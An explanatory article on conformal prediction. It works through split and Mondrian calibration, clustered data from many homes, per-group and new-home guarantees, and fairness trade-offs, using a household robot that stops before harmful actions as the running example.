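# Conformal calibration across many homes, with guarantees per home, per user group and for new homes

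## What conformal calibration promises, and why data from many homes complicate it

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that put an error bound on a predictive model's output, however good or bad the model is. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form in 1998, and the most widely used variant, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002. The method compares a new case with labelled examples that the model did not see in training, and it sets a cutoff so that the probability of the new case falling on the wrong side is at most a chosen level, α. The bound holds for small samples and any data distribution, but it depends on a symmetry between the examples and the new case, called exchangeability. Examples from many separate places, such as hospitals, classrooms or homes, usually lack this symmetry.

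Suppose a household robot should stop and ask before it does something harmful, such as setting down hot tea within reach of a toddler. Before each action, a model in the robot predicts the probability that the action is harmful. To decide how high that probability may go before the robot stops, the manufacturer collects examples in 50 homes. People in each home review the robot's actions until they have found 40 that they judge harmful, for a total of 2,000. Each harmful action is one episode. Its score s is 1 minus the predicted harm probability, so a score near 0 means the model confidently and correctly predicted harm, and a score near 1 means it rated a harmful action as safe. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use the same score for image classifiers, where it is 1 minus the probability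 that the model gave to the true class.

Calibration turns the scores into a threshold T. In use, the robot computes s for every action, harmful or not, and stops on each one with s at most T. A larger T means more stopping. A miss is a harmful action with a score above T, on which the robot carries on. (Statisticians call a miss "miscoverage" and the share of harmful actions caught "coverage", so a miss rate of 10% is a coverage of 90%.)

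### Setting the threshold

Split conformal calibration takes four steps.

1. Train the harm model on separate data, which fixes the score.
2. Compute the scores of the n calibration episodes and sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Compute k = ceil((1 − α)(n + 1)), where ceil means rounding up to a whole number.
4. Set T to the k-th smallest score. If k is larger than n, set T to infinity.

Suppose there are nine episodes, with scores 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09, 0.11, 0.16, 0.23, 0.31 and 0.58. For α = 0.2, k is 8 and T is 0.31, so the robot stops whenever the predicted harm probability is 69% or more. For α = 0.1, k is 9 and T is 0.58, so the robot stops at 42% or more. For α = 0.05, k is 10, but there are only nine scores, so T is infinite and the robot stops every time it tries to act. An infinite T is a trivial threshold because it meets any bound on misses but makes the robot useless.

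The first step uses separate data because a model tends to fit its own training examples too well. Calibrating on those examples would give lower scores than fresh examples would, so T would be too small and the robot would miss more than it should. For a robot that will go to new homes, the training data should come from homes outside the 50 used for calibration, not just from other episodes in those homes. Otherwise the model will have been trained on the calibration homes but not on the next customer's home.

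The bound holds however poor the model is, but it covers only harmful actions, because only those were used in the calibration. It does not limit the number of needless stops. If the model's predictions were pure noise, harmful and harmless actions would have similar scores, and a threshold that catches 90% of the harmful actions would also stop the robot on about 90% of the harmless ones.

### Why the bound holds

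Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are also exchangeable, but they are not independent, because each draw changes which names are left. The proof requires only exchangeability, which is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution.

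Write s_new for the score of the next harmful action, and assume for now that no two scores are equal. If the n calibration scores and s_new are exchangeable, then s_new is equally likely to be the smallest of the n + 1 scores, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Each rank has probability 1/(n + 1). The robot catches the new action when s_new is at most the k-th smallest calibration score, which happens exactly when s_new has rank k or lower among all n + 1. Therefore

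P(s_new ≤ T) = k/(n + 1) = ceil((1 − α)(n + 1))/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

and the probability of a miss is at most α. Rounding up adds less than one rank, so the miss probability also stays above α − 1/(n + 1): the procedure wastes little. Ties between scores can only make misses rarer. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the proof in full, ties included.

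The same arithmetic fixes the smallest usable sample. A finite threshold requires k ≤ n, which works out to α(n + 1) ≥ 1, or

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A nontrivial threshold requires at least 9 episodes for α = 0.1, 19 for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01. With only eight episodes, the next score has a one in nine chance of being the highest so far. Since 1/9 is more than 10%, even the largest observed score is too low a cutoff for α = 0.1. (*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) uses a strict inequality in the condition for one of its constructions because its rule treats the borderline case differently, a difference of one example.) A single home with 40 episodes can therefore support its own threshold at α = 0.1, using the 37th smallest score, and at α = 0.05, using the 39th. At α = 0.01 the rule requires the 41st smallest score, but there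 are only 40, so the threshold is trivial.

### What happens with one particular calibration set

The probability in the proof is taken over both the calibration episodes and the new action. But a manufacturer calibrates once and ships one T, whose miss rate may be above or below α. The rank argument bounds the average miss rate over the calibration sets the manufacturer might have collected.

How far a single threshold can stray has an exact answer when the scores are distinct and independent. Its coverage follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1:

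coverage of T ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), with l = floor(α(n + 1)),

where floor means rounding down. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive it in a few lines. Replace each score by the share of the population that scores no higher. The n replaced scores are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the coverage of T is simply the k-th smallest of them, which has this Beta distribution because k = n + 1 − l.

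With nine episodes and α = 0.1, the distribution of coverage is Beta(9, 1). Its mean is 90%, but the true miss rate has a 39% chance of exceeding 10% and a 13% chance of exceeding 20%. With 40 episodes the distribution is Beta(37, 4), and the chance of exceeding 10% is still 42%, but the chance of exceeding 20% drops to about 3%. With 2,000 independent episodes, roughly 95% of calibration sets would give a miss rate between 8.7% and 11.3%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 examples as a rule of thumb, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%. More data narrow the spread but barely change the average, so even a very large calibration set has close to an even chance of giving a miss rate slightly above α. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the frequency of calibration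 sets with low coverage depends on its lower tail.

A manufacturer can reduce this risk by calibrating more strictly. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a method: choose a permitted probability η of an unlucky calibration set, and run the procedure at α − √(ln(1/η)/(2n)) instead of α. For η = 0.1 and 2,000 independent episodes, that means calibrating at 7.6% to be 90% sure of a miss rate of at most 10%. For 40 episodes the correction is 17 percentage points, which is more than α itself, so the method can't be used. The exact Beta distribution still works for 40 episodes, and it shows that taking the 39th smallest score instead of the 37th cuts the chance of a miss rate above 10% from 42% to 8%.

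These calculations require independent scores. Exchangeability was enough for the average miss rate, but Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that it does not ensure that the sorted calibration scores will be close to the population's true quantiles. Unless they are, the miss rate of any single threshold is unreliable.

### Why 2,000 pooled episodes are not 2,000 examples

The rank argument does not justify sorting all 2,000 scores into one list, taking the 1,801st smallest for α = 0.1, and using that T in a home outside the 50. Exchangeability would require two episodes from home 1 to have the same joint distribution as one episode from home 1 and one from the new home. But two episodes from home 1 share the same rooms, residents and clutter, so their scores tend to be alike, and the new home shares none of this with home 1. Dunn and colleagues point out that when any patient in a dataset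 has more than one observation, an observation on a new patient is no longer exchangeable with the pool. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, describe the same problem for children sampled from classrooms, and note the one trivial exception, in which every group holds a single observation.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all harmful actions within a home get the same score, and only the homes differ. The sorted list then consists of 50 blocks of 40 equal scores. For α = 0.01 the rule picks the 1,981st smallest score, which lies in the top block, so T is the score of the worst calibration home. A new home is worse than all 50 with probability 1/51, or 2.0%, which is about twice the permitted miss rate despite the 2,000 calibration examples. For α = 0.05 the miss probability is 3/51, or 5.9%. For α = 0.1 it is 5/51, or 9.8%, which is within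 the bound only because of rounding.

Coverage also varies more from one calibration set to another when episodes are clustered by home. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, studies a pooled cutoff when the data come in independent clusters. If all members of a cluster are identical, coverage follows a Beta distribution that depends on the number of clusters. For 50 homes and α = 0.1, this is Beta(46, 5), with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 2,000 independent episodes. When members of a cluster are only partly alike, Noonan proves that clustering multiplies the large-sample variance of coverage by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per cluster and the correlation ρ measures how strongly two members of a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff. With 40 episodes per home, the 2,000 episodes fix the threshold about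 as precisely as 408 independent episodes would if ρ = 0.1, or 98 if ρ = 0.5.

The correlation between the scores themselves cannot replace ρ. Noonan constructs pairs of scores with zero correlation for which ρ at the 90% level is 0.44. ρ also depends on the cutoff. In a collection of newspaper text, about 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents were equivalent to 217 independent sentences with a cutoff at the median and 621 with a cutoff at the 95th percentile. Putting such an effective sample size into the ordinary conformal formula does not produce a guarantee, because the factor describes the spread of coverage but does not determine its average.

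In the running example each home supplies 40 episodes, but real collections are seldom so even. If 49 homes supplied 20 episodes each and one household supplied 1,020, that household would hold more than half of the list from which T comes. The imbalance is worse when harder homes supply more data, which may well happen here because a home in which the robot often errs produces harmful actions faster. Noonan measured the effect of weighting in a public dataset of 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, with between 8 and 135 solutions per question. The same cutoff covered 89.1% when every partial solution counted equally and 84.1% when every question did. The first figure is the coverage for a random partial solution and the second is the coverage for a random question, so a manufacturer that sells to homes has to decide which kind of coverage it means.

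Two common precautions do not repair the problem. One is to keep all of a subject's data on the same side of the split between calibration and test. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of automatic checks on passport-style photographs, does this. According to the paper, disjoint subjects prevent identities from leaking between the two sets but do not make the images exchangeable, and a formal subject-level guarantee is left to future work.

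The other precaution is to shuffle all the data at random, split them again many times, and check that coverage is right on average. It will be, because shuffling makes the data exchangeable. Noonan cites a language-processing system with a 95% target that reached 95.0% over 200 such random splits and 90.6% on its original test set. Clustering may or may not explain that gap. For the robot, shuffling would put episodes from every home in both the calibration and test sets, so it would test the threshold on homes that had helped to set it.

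### Four different guarantees

Lee and colleagues replace ordinary exchangeability with hierarchical exchangeability, a weaker condition that fits data from many homes. It requires the homes to be exchangeable with one another and the episodes within each home to be exchangeable among themselves, but it does not require episodes from different homes to be exchangeable.

When homes differ, "the miss rate is at most 10%" can mean several things. Let K be the number of calibration homes, N_k the number of episodes from home k, and M_k(T) the share of harmful actions in home k that score above T. The new home is home K + 1.

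| Guarantee | In symbols | Random | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each known home: in every calibration home, the next harmful action is a miss with probability at most α | P(s_new in home k > T_k) ≤ α, for every k from 1 to K | Home k's calibration episodes and its next harmful action | The home |
| Each user group: the same, for the next harmful action involving a member of the group | P(s_new > T_g, given group g) ≤ α, for every g | The group's calibration episodes and its next harmful action, including whose home it occurs in | The group |
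| Average new home: one random harmful action in one random new home is a miss with probability at most α | P(s_new in home K + 1 > T) ≤ α | The calibration homes and their episodes, the new home, and the action | The population of homes |
| Most new homes: with probability at least 1 − δ, the new home's own miss rate is at most α | P(M_K+1(T) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ | The calibration homes and their episodes, the new home, and its actions taken together | The population of homes |

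In all four the score is fixed as well, since training came first.

For a known home, the manufacturer can run the four steps on that home's episodes alone, with n = N_k, so differences between homes do not matter. Mondrian calibration, which calibrates separately in non-overlapping groups, does the same for groups of users such as wheelchair users or families with small children. A group guarantee still averages within the group, so a threshold for wheelchair users may work well for most of them and badly for one. If the group's episodes come from a few homes with many episodes each, pooling them causes the same problem as pooling across all homes, on a smaller scale.

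Lee and colleagues regard prediction for a new group as fundamentally different from prediction for a group already in the data. Their method for new groups, hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), gives each home equal total weight and yields the average-home guarantee. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, define both guarantees for new homes side by side, with "environments" in place of homes. They call the stronger one (α, δ)-coverage and state it for the whole batch of examples observed in the new environment. They argue for it on the grounds that someone who enters a new environment usually expects to make many predictions there, and a bound on one random prediction does not describe how the batch will turn out. Here δ covers the combined chance of unlucky calibration data and an unusual new home, whereas the η of the previous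 pages covered only an unlucky calibration set.

The same threshold can meet some of these guarantees and fail others. Suppose a threshold leaves a miss rate of 5% in nine homes out of ten and 55% in the tenth. The average is (9 × 5% + 55%)/10 = 10%, so the threshold meets the average-home bound at α = 0.1. It fails the most-homes guarantee for any δ below 0.1, because one home in ten is far over the limit. It also fails the guarantee for known homes, because in the tenth home the robot goes ahead with more than half of its harmful actions. Whether it passes for user groups depends on which homes are in each group. If the tenth home is grouped with four of the others, that group's miss rate is 15%. If it is the only home in its group, the rate is 55%. Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme example, in which a method achieves 90% coverage by always covering the 90% majority and never covering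 the 10% minority. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) also argues that validity on average is not enough for reliability in subgroups.

The most-homes guarantee can hold even when the average error rate exceeds α, because it sets no limit on the remaining homes. For example, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, nine homes with error rates of 10% and one with 100% satisfy the guarantee, but their average is 19%.

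A bound on the average miss rate also implies a weaker bound for most homes. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) applies Markov's inequality to coverage across different inputs, and the same step works across homes. If the miss rate is at most α on average, then with probability at least 1 − δ a new home's rate is at most α/δ. When α and δ are both 0.1, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% in nine homes out of ten this way, the manufacturer would have to calibrate for an average of 1%. Knowing how much homes differ can tighten the bound. If σ is the standard deviation of the miss rate across homes, Cantelli's inequality, which Colombo also uses, gives the bound α + σ√((1 − δ)/δ). In the example of nine homes and a tenth with a miss rate of 55%, σ is 0.15 and the bound is also 55%. In practice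 σ has to be estimated from data, which introduces further error.

The table has no row for a guarantee that holds in every new home. Duchi and colleagues extend earlier impossibility results to show that coverage conditional on the environment cannot be guaranteed in general, although approximate versions can hold. In the example, the 50 homes may not include some rare kind of home in which the model rates nearly every harmful action as safe. No calculation on the 2,000 episodes can reveal such a home, and only an infinite T would be sure to cover it.

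## A separate threshold for each known home or user group

Mondrian calibration provides the guarantees for known homes and for user groups with only a small change to the four calibration steps. It is named after the painter Piet Mondrian, whose best-known pictures consist of separate coloured rectangles.

1. Choose a function g that assigns every possible example to exactly one group. For per-home thresholds, g returns the number of the home.
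2. Sort the calibration episodes into their groups, and write n_g for the number in group g.
3. In each group, apply the usual rule for the threshold with n_g in place of n, and call the result T_g.
4. In use, look up the group of the action at hand and stop if its score is at most that group's T_g.

The manufacturer may choose g using training data, but not using the calibration scores. If it sorted homes into "easy" and "difficult" by their calibration scores, the next episode in an "easy" home would not be exchangeable with the low scores that put the home in that group. Groups also must not overlap, so counting a wheelchair user with a small child in two groups requires a different method.

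Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the bound by applying the rank argument inside one group. The proof assumes that the n calibration episodes and the new one are exchangeable. Suppose we fix which episodes belong to group g, for example numbers 3, 7 and 12 and the new one. Swapping these four among themselves changes neither the list of members nor the joint distribution, so they are exchangeable even when the membership is known. The rest of the earlier proof then applies with n_g in place of n. The bound holds for every possible list of members, so it also holds on average over the lists.

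A single home requires a weaker assumption, because only its own past episodes and its next one have to be exchangeable. When a user group spans several homes, clustering by home can break exchangeability, as it does in the pooled list.

### Groups defined by harm as well as by home

The function g can depend on an example's features (the home, the room, the person nearby), its label (harmful or harmless), or both. The label is unknown when the robot is about to act, so the procedure tries each possible label. The running example tries only "harmful", because the robot stops whenever it cannot rule that label out, so it was already a Mondrian procedure. With a separate threshold for each home, g depends on both features and label, so one group is "harmful actions in home 12".

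A manufacturer could also set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, such as burns, falls and broken property, and have the robot stop unless it can rule out all of them. This works poorly for rare harms because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, a label with too few calibration examples ends up in every prediction set. At α = 0.1, a manufacturer with only five examples of burns could never rule out a burn, so its robots would stop on every action.

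A bound on overall error would be much less useful than the bound on missed harms. If 1% of actions are harmful, a robot that never stops is wrong only 1% of the time, so it meets a 10% limit on overall error even though it misses every harmful action. Calibration on harmful actions prevents this, but it does not limit overall error. A robot that misses 10% of harmful actions and stops on 40% of harmless ones is wrong on nearly 40% of all actions.

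It also doesn't determine what share of the robot's completed actions is harmful, because that depends on how often the robot attempts harmful actions. With the same two rates, if 1% of attempted actions are harmful, about 0.2% of completed actions are harmful. In a home where 20% of attempted actions are harmful, 4% of completed actions are harmful.

### Three homes with 8, 25 and 200 episodes

The amount of data in a home determines whether its threshold is finite and how far its true miss rate may be from α. The table shows this for three homes at α = 0.1, using the Beta distribution of coverage.

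| Home | Episodes | Threshold | Average miss rate | Range holding 90% of possible miss rates | Chance of more than 10% | Chance of more than 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Infinite | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 25 | 24th smallest score | 7.7% | 1.4% to 17.6% | 27% | 9% |
| C | 200 | 181st smallest score | 10.0% | 6.7% to 13.6% | 47% | 1.5% |

Home A has scores for only eight harmful actions, but the rule sets the threshold at the ninth smallest score. The robot therefore stops on every action until someone labels a ninth harmful action.

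Home B has a finite threshold, but a single episode can change it substantially. T is the second-highest score. Suppose the two highest scores are 0.58 and 0.90. T is then 0.58, and the robot stops at a predicted harm probability of 42%. If the next harmful action scores 0.95, T becomes the 25th of 26 scores, which is 0.90, and the robot stops at 10%. A new high score also moves the threshold in home C up by one place, but neighbouring values among 200 scores are usually close together, so the threshold usually changes little.

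Home C is more likely than home B to exceed a 10% miss rate because of rounding. With home B's 25 episodes, the rule uses the rank that gives an average miss rate of 7.7%, because the next available rank would give 11.5%. When home B does exceed 10%, it tends to do so by more than home C. Using home B's highest score as its threshold would cut its chance of exceeding 10% from 27% to 7%, but would cause more stops.

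Several harmful actions from one untidy afternoon are not independent, so the real spread is likely to be wider than these ranges.

### When the home or the robot changes

Home C has the steadiest threshold but may have the oldest data. If its residents find one harmful action a day, 200 episodes take more than six months to collect. During that time a baby may learn to walk, a grandparent may move in, or the family may rearrange the kitchen. Changes like these could violate the assumption behind the rank argument, that the next harmful action could just as well have come at any earlier point in those months.

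Suppose that after the baby starts walking, 30% of harmful actions are of a new kind, and half of these score above T and are missed. Even if the threshold still misses only 10% of the other harmful actions, the total miss rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%. More episodes from before the change would not help, since they only estimate T more precisely for the home as it was then.

The residents can check for such a change by labelling new episodes. If the 200 old episodes and the next 20 are all exchangeable, the probability that six or more of the 20 are misses is 1.5%, so six misses would be good evidence of a change. But the check would often fail to detect a change. If the true miss rate had doubled to 20%, six or more misses would appear only about one time in five, and at 30% a little more than half the time. The check also depends on people noticing the misses, because a miss is a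 case in which the robot did not ask. If the residents do find a change and keep only their 25 most recent episodes, home C is in the same position as home B.

Updating the robot's harm model changes the scores, but the manufacturer can rescore the stored episodes with the new model, provided it did not train the new model on them. An update to the robot's behaviour is harder to handle because it changes which actions the robot attempts and how people act around it, and the stored episodes don't record these changes.

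Even switching on the threshold for the first time is a change of this sort. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this endogenous distribution shift. They study vehicles and other agents that plan their motion around one another. When a planner learns a safety margin from recorded encounters, it keeps a different distance from the other agents, they react to that distance, and the recordings no longer represent the encounters that follow. In a home, people may walk closer to a robot they have seen stop for them.

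Binny and Dixit address this by recalibrating repeatedly on data collected under the latest threshold. They prove that the process converges if each change in behaviour produces a smaller change in the next round. In simulations with two and three agents, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the theory for this kind of iterative calibration shows convergence, but not coverage after each update.

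*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) obtains a guarantee for every round. It starts from the observation, also made in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), that a threshold holds only for the policy in use when the calibration data were collected. Before each update, the method bounds how far the planned change could alter other people's paths and adds a corresponding margin to the threshold. It was tested on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter. The bound requires a constant for how strongly a person reacts to the machine. Nobody has such a constant for a toddler and a household robot, so the size of the margin would be a guess.

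*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead reweights the calibration data to account for the choice of a new policy. Reweighting can only use situations that the old data contain. If an update lets the robot carry hot pans for the first time, the old episodes can't show how well the model recognises the danger, however they are weighted. After such an update it is safer to calibrate on new episodes, but the home returns to a trivial threshold until it has nine of them.

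### Small groups in a survey of 4,591 people

Thresholds for user groups have the same small-sample problem. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* tested them on a 2024 Pew Research Center survey. The task was to use a person's other answers to predict which of five answers they would give on whether AI's impact will be positive or negative. For each person, the method returned a prediction set, a list of plausible answers that should contain the true one 90% of the time. The study divided 4,591 respondents into 12 groups by race and education, and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the data. The calibration groups held between 32 and 355 people.

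With a single threshold and the strongest of the four prediction models, the sets covered the true answer 90.5% of the time overall. But in a typical split, coverage was 13.5 percentage points higher in the best-covered group than in the worst-covered one. Separate thresholds widened this gap slightly, to 14.7 points, and lengthened the average set from 3.24 to 3.28 answers. Set size changed most in small groups. Among Black respondents with a college degree, who supplied 45 calibration cases, the sets grew by 0.44 answers on average, while in the largest group they shrank slightly. The study concludes that group-specific calibration does not reliably fix unfairness in surveys like this one.

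The study's own figures for each group, averaged over the 100 splits, are a better guide to how the method performs. With a single threshold, coverage ranged from 86.7% for Black respondents with a college degree to 92.3% for the best-covered group. With separate thresholds, it ranged from 89.7% to 93.5%, so no group was more than half a point below the target. This is consistent with the group guarantee, which applies to average coverage over calibration sets.

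Small test groups also explain part of the gap within a single split. The smallest group had about 32 people, so one person moved its coverage by three points. A rough calculation suggests that even if every group's true coverage were exactly 90%, chance alone would produce a gap of around 10 points between the highest and lowest of the 12 groups. Separate thresholds add more noise because each is based on fewer cases. This noise matters to a manufacturer, which calibrates only once. Still, the results are better evidence that 45 cases give an unstable threshold than that group calibration is inherently unfair.

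The study also tried moving each group's threshold part of the way towards the common one, and further for smaller groups. With this compromise, the gap was 13.3 points and the average set contained 3.25 answers. The compromise has no coverage guarantee, because a mixture of two thresholds no longer has a known rank. *pintervals* (Randahl, Hjort and Williams, 2026), a description of a software package, mentions that small groups can also be merged if their scores have similar distributions.

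### Equal coverage and unequal outcomes

Large groups remove the noise in separate thresholds but not their other drawbacks. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used health survey data from 442,067 Americans to predict who had had a heart attack. When the model could not exclude either answer, it deferred the case to a clinician. A single threshold with a 90% coverage target covered 99% of adults under 40 but only 82% of those over 60, the group at highest risk. Separate thresholds by age and sex brought every group to 90%.

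To achieve this, the model referred 71% of people over 60 to a clinician, up from 59%. For 9.5% of the youngest group, it now rejected both answers and returned an empty set. Coverage in that group also fell from 99% to 90%, because calibrating a group to α lets its error rate rise to α if it was lower before. Bin Tareaf and colleagues preferred a mixed policy, with the common threshold for the youngest group and separate thresholds for the others. It did better than using either kind of threshold for everyone, under every weighting of penalties that they tried.

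*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether equal coverage makes outcomes more equal, using 600 paid participants. The three tasks were naming a person's occupation from a photograph, naming it from a short biography, and recognising an emotion in a voice recording. A quarter of the participants in each task worked unaided. The others saw prediction sets made with a single threshold, a separate threshold for each group, or a non-conformal method that fixes the average set size. The groups were based on the age or gender of the people shown, described or recorded, not of the participants.

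For each group, Cresswell and colleagues estimated how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer, then divided the largest estimate by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means the groups benefited equally.

| Task and groups | Thresholds | Coverage gap | Set-size gap | Benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, four age groups | Single | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| | Separate | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
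| Biographies, two genders | Single | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| | Separate | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| Voices, two genders | Single | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| | Separate | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, separate thresholds evened out coverage across groups but made the sets' benefit to people's accuracy less equal. For photographs of older people, the odds of a correct answer were 8% higher than without help when the sets came from a single threshold and 9% lower when they came from separate thresholds, though neither difference was statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the unequal benefit to set size, because people answer more accurately when the set is smaller. With a fixed model, the only way to raise coverage in a difficult group is to enlarge its sets, which makes them less helpful. Cresswell and colleagues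 recommend equalising set sizes instead, or equalising how often the set contains a single answer.

One of their results does not fit this advice. In the biography task, the non-conformal method gave both genders sets of almost exactly the same average size, yet the benefits were as unequal as with separate thresholds, with a ratio of 1.34. Across the experiments, similar set sizes generally went with similar benefits but did not ensure them.

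*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same authors, replaced the human participants with language models to compare five calibration methods on four datasets. Separate thresholds again gave less equal benefits than a single threshold in all three original tasks. The effect sizes differed a good deal from the human results. For voices, the benefit ratio with separate thresholds was 1.79 with a language model and 1.28 with people. In every dataset, benefits tended to be less equal for methods with smaller coverage gaps and more equal for methods with smaller set-size gaps, although each trend is based on only five methods.

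Liu and colleagues advise against calibrating by demographic group. They favour clustering the possible answers by difficulty and giving each cluster one threshold that applies to everybody. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) instead aims to reduce disparities while keeping a coverage guarantee for each group.

### What this means for a robot that asks for help

The participants in these experiments answered every question themselves, with the set as an aid, but a resident gets a say only when the household robot stops. A miss therefore means that the harmful action goes ahead, so equal coverage is closer to an equal outcome here than it was in the experiments. Larger sets correspond to more stops.

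An example with invented figures shows the trade-off. There are two groups of users, A and B, and the harm model works less well for group B, perhaps because few of its members were in the training data. Group A accounts for two thirds of harmful actions.

| | Missed harms, A | Missed harms, B | Harmless actions stopped, A | Harmless actions stopped, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 4% | 22% | 5% | 12% |
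| Separate thresholds | 10% | 10% | 3% | 30% |

If the robot attempts 200 harmless actions a day, separate thresholds cause six needless interruptions in a group A home and 60 in a group B home. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Tasar (2025) to measure unfairness by this kind of difference between groups, called a "deferral gap". Sixty interruptions a day may make the robot nearly useless to someone who relies on it to eat or get dressed. But equalising the interruptions would require the robot to stop less often for group B, and it would then miss more harms in that group than the guarantee allows.

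Frequent questions may also weaken the protection. Under the guarantee, a harmful action counts as caught once the robot stops to ask, even if the user then approves it. Suppose both groups have a 10% miss rate, but users in group B, tired of being asked, approve 20% of the harmful actions on which the robot stops, while users in group A approve only 5%. Then 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 28% of harmful actions go ahead in group B, compared with 10% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5% in group A. Calibration scores don't record how users answer, so whether they would behave like this has to be measured in homes.

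Separate thresholds raised the miss rate in group A from 4% to 10%, but the manufacturer can avoid this increase by giving each group the larger of its own threshold and the common one. A larger T can only reduce misses, so the bound still holds for both groups. Group A keeps its 4% miss rate, with ten needless stops a day instead of six, and group B still has 60 needless stops a day. Reducing group B's number without missing more harms requires a model that better distinguishes harmful from harmless actions in its homes, and therefore probably more training data from them.

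## Groups that overlap or have few examples

The manufacturer wants to miss at most 10% of harmful actions in homes with toddlers, in homes with dogs and in homes with older residents. A home with a toddler, a dog and an older resident belongs to all three groups. Mondrian calibration requires non-overlapping groups, so it would have to treat every combination as a separate group. Three groups make eight combinations, and ten make 1,024. With 1,024 combinations, 2,000 episodes average about two per combination, but a finite threshold at α = 0.1 requires at least nine.

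### Taking the largest threshold

A simple solution is to calibrate each group on all of its episodes, ignoring the overlap, and then use the largest threshold that applies to the home. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, attribute this rule to Barber and colleagues. If a home has a toddler, a dog and an older resident, and the thresholds for those groups are 0.70, 0.45 and 0.58, the robot uses 0.70. Raising a threshold never adds misses, so all three bounds hold.

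The drawback is that the robot stops more often. It now stops at a predicted harm probability of 30%, whereas with the dog threshold alone it would stop at 55%. Suppose half of the dog group's harmful actions happen in homes that also have a toddler, and the dog threshold misses 14% of those and 6% of the rest. If the toddler threshold cuts the 14% to 4%, the dog group's miss rate falls from 10% to 5%, half of what the manufacturer allowed. Groups with few examples cause even more stopping. If the manufacturer adds a group for homes with parrots and has only five episodes from it, the parrot threshold is infinite. Every home with a parrot then has an infinite threshold too, so the robot always stops there, however much data the home's other groups have.

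### Fitting the threshold by regression

Jung and colleagues propose a threshold that is a sum of one weight for each group the action belongs to:

T(x) = Σ β_g · 1{x is in group g}.

One of the groups can be "all homes". The home in the example then has the threshold β_all + β_toddler + β_dog + β_older, where any of the weights may be negative. The manufacturer chooses the weights that minimise the total quantile loss, also called pinball loss, over the calibration episodes. For an episode with score s and threshold T, the loss is

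(1 − α)(s − T) if s ≥ T, and α(T − s) if s < T.

At α = 0.1, a missed episode costs 0.9 for every unit by which its score exceeds the threshold, and a caught one costs 0.1 for every unit by which it falls short. If there is only one weight, the minimum is the ordinary 90% quantile of the scores. With several weights, the same trade-off balances the misses in every group:

1. Raise β_dog by a tiny amount ε. The threshold rises by ε for every episode in a home with a dog, and for no others.
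2. Each missed episode in the dog group now costs (1 − α)ε less, and each caught one costs αε more.
3. At the minimum these changes must cancel, so (1 − α) × missed = α × caught.
4. Missed and caught episodes together make up the group, so the number missed is α times the size of the group.

For example, 300 episodes from homes with dogs would include 30 misses and 270 catches, since 0.9 × 30 = 0.1 × 270. The same argument applies to every weight. An episode from the home with the toddler, the dog and the older resident appears in four of these equations, one for each of its three groups and one for all homes. The fit satisfies them all at once.

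The argument does not cover episodes whose score lies exactly on the threshold, where the loss has a kink. With d groups and distinct scores, there can be at most d such episodes. A group of n_g episodes therefore has at most αn_g calibration misses and at least αn_g − d, as Duchi (2025) shows in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*.

Balance within each group does not guarantee balance within each combination of groups. Suppose harmful actions are split equally among homes with a toddler and a dog, homes with only a toddler, homes with only a dog, and homes with neither. Miss rates of 15%, 5%, 5% and 15%, respectively, would satisfy the equations for toddlers, for dogs and for all homes, yet homes with both would be well over the limit. The manufacturer can add "toddler and dog" as another group, but must then estimate one more weight.

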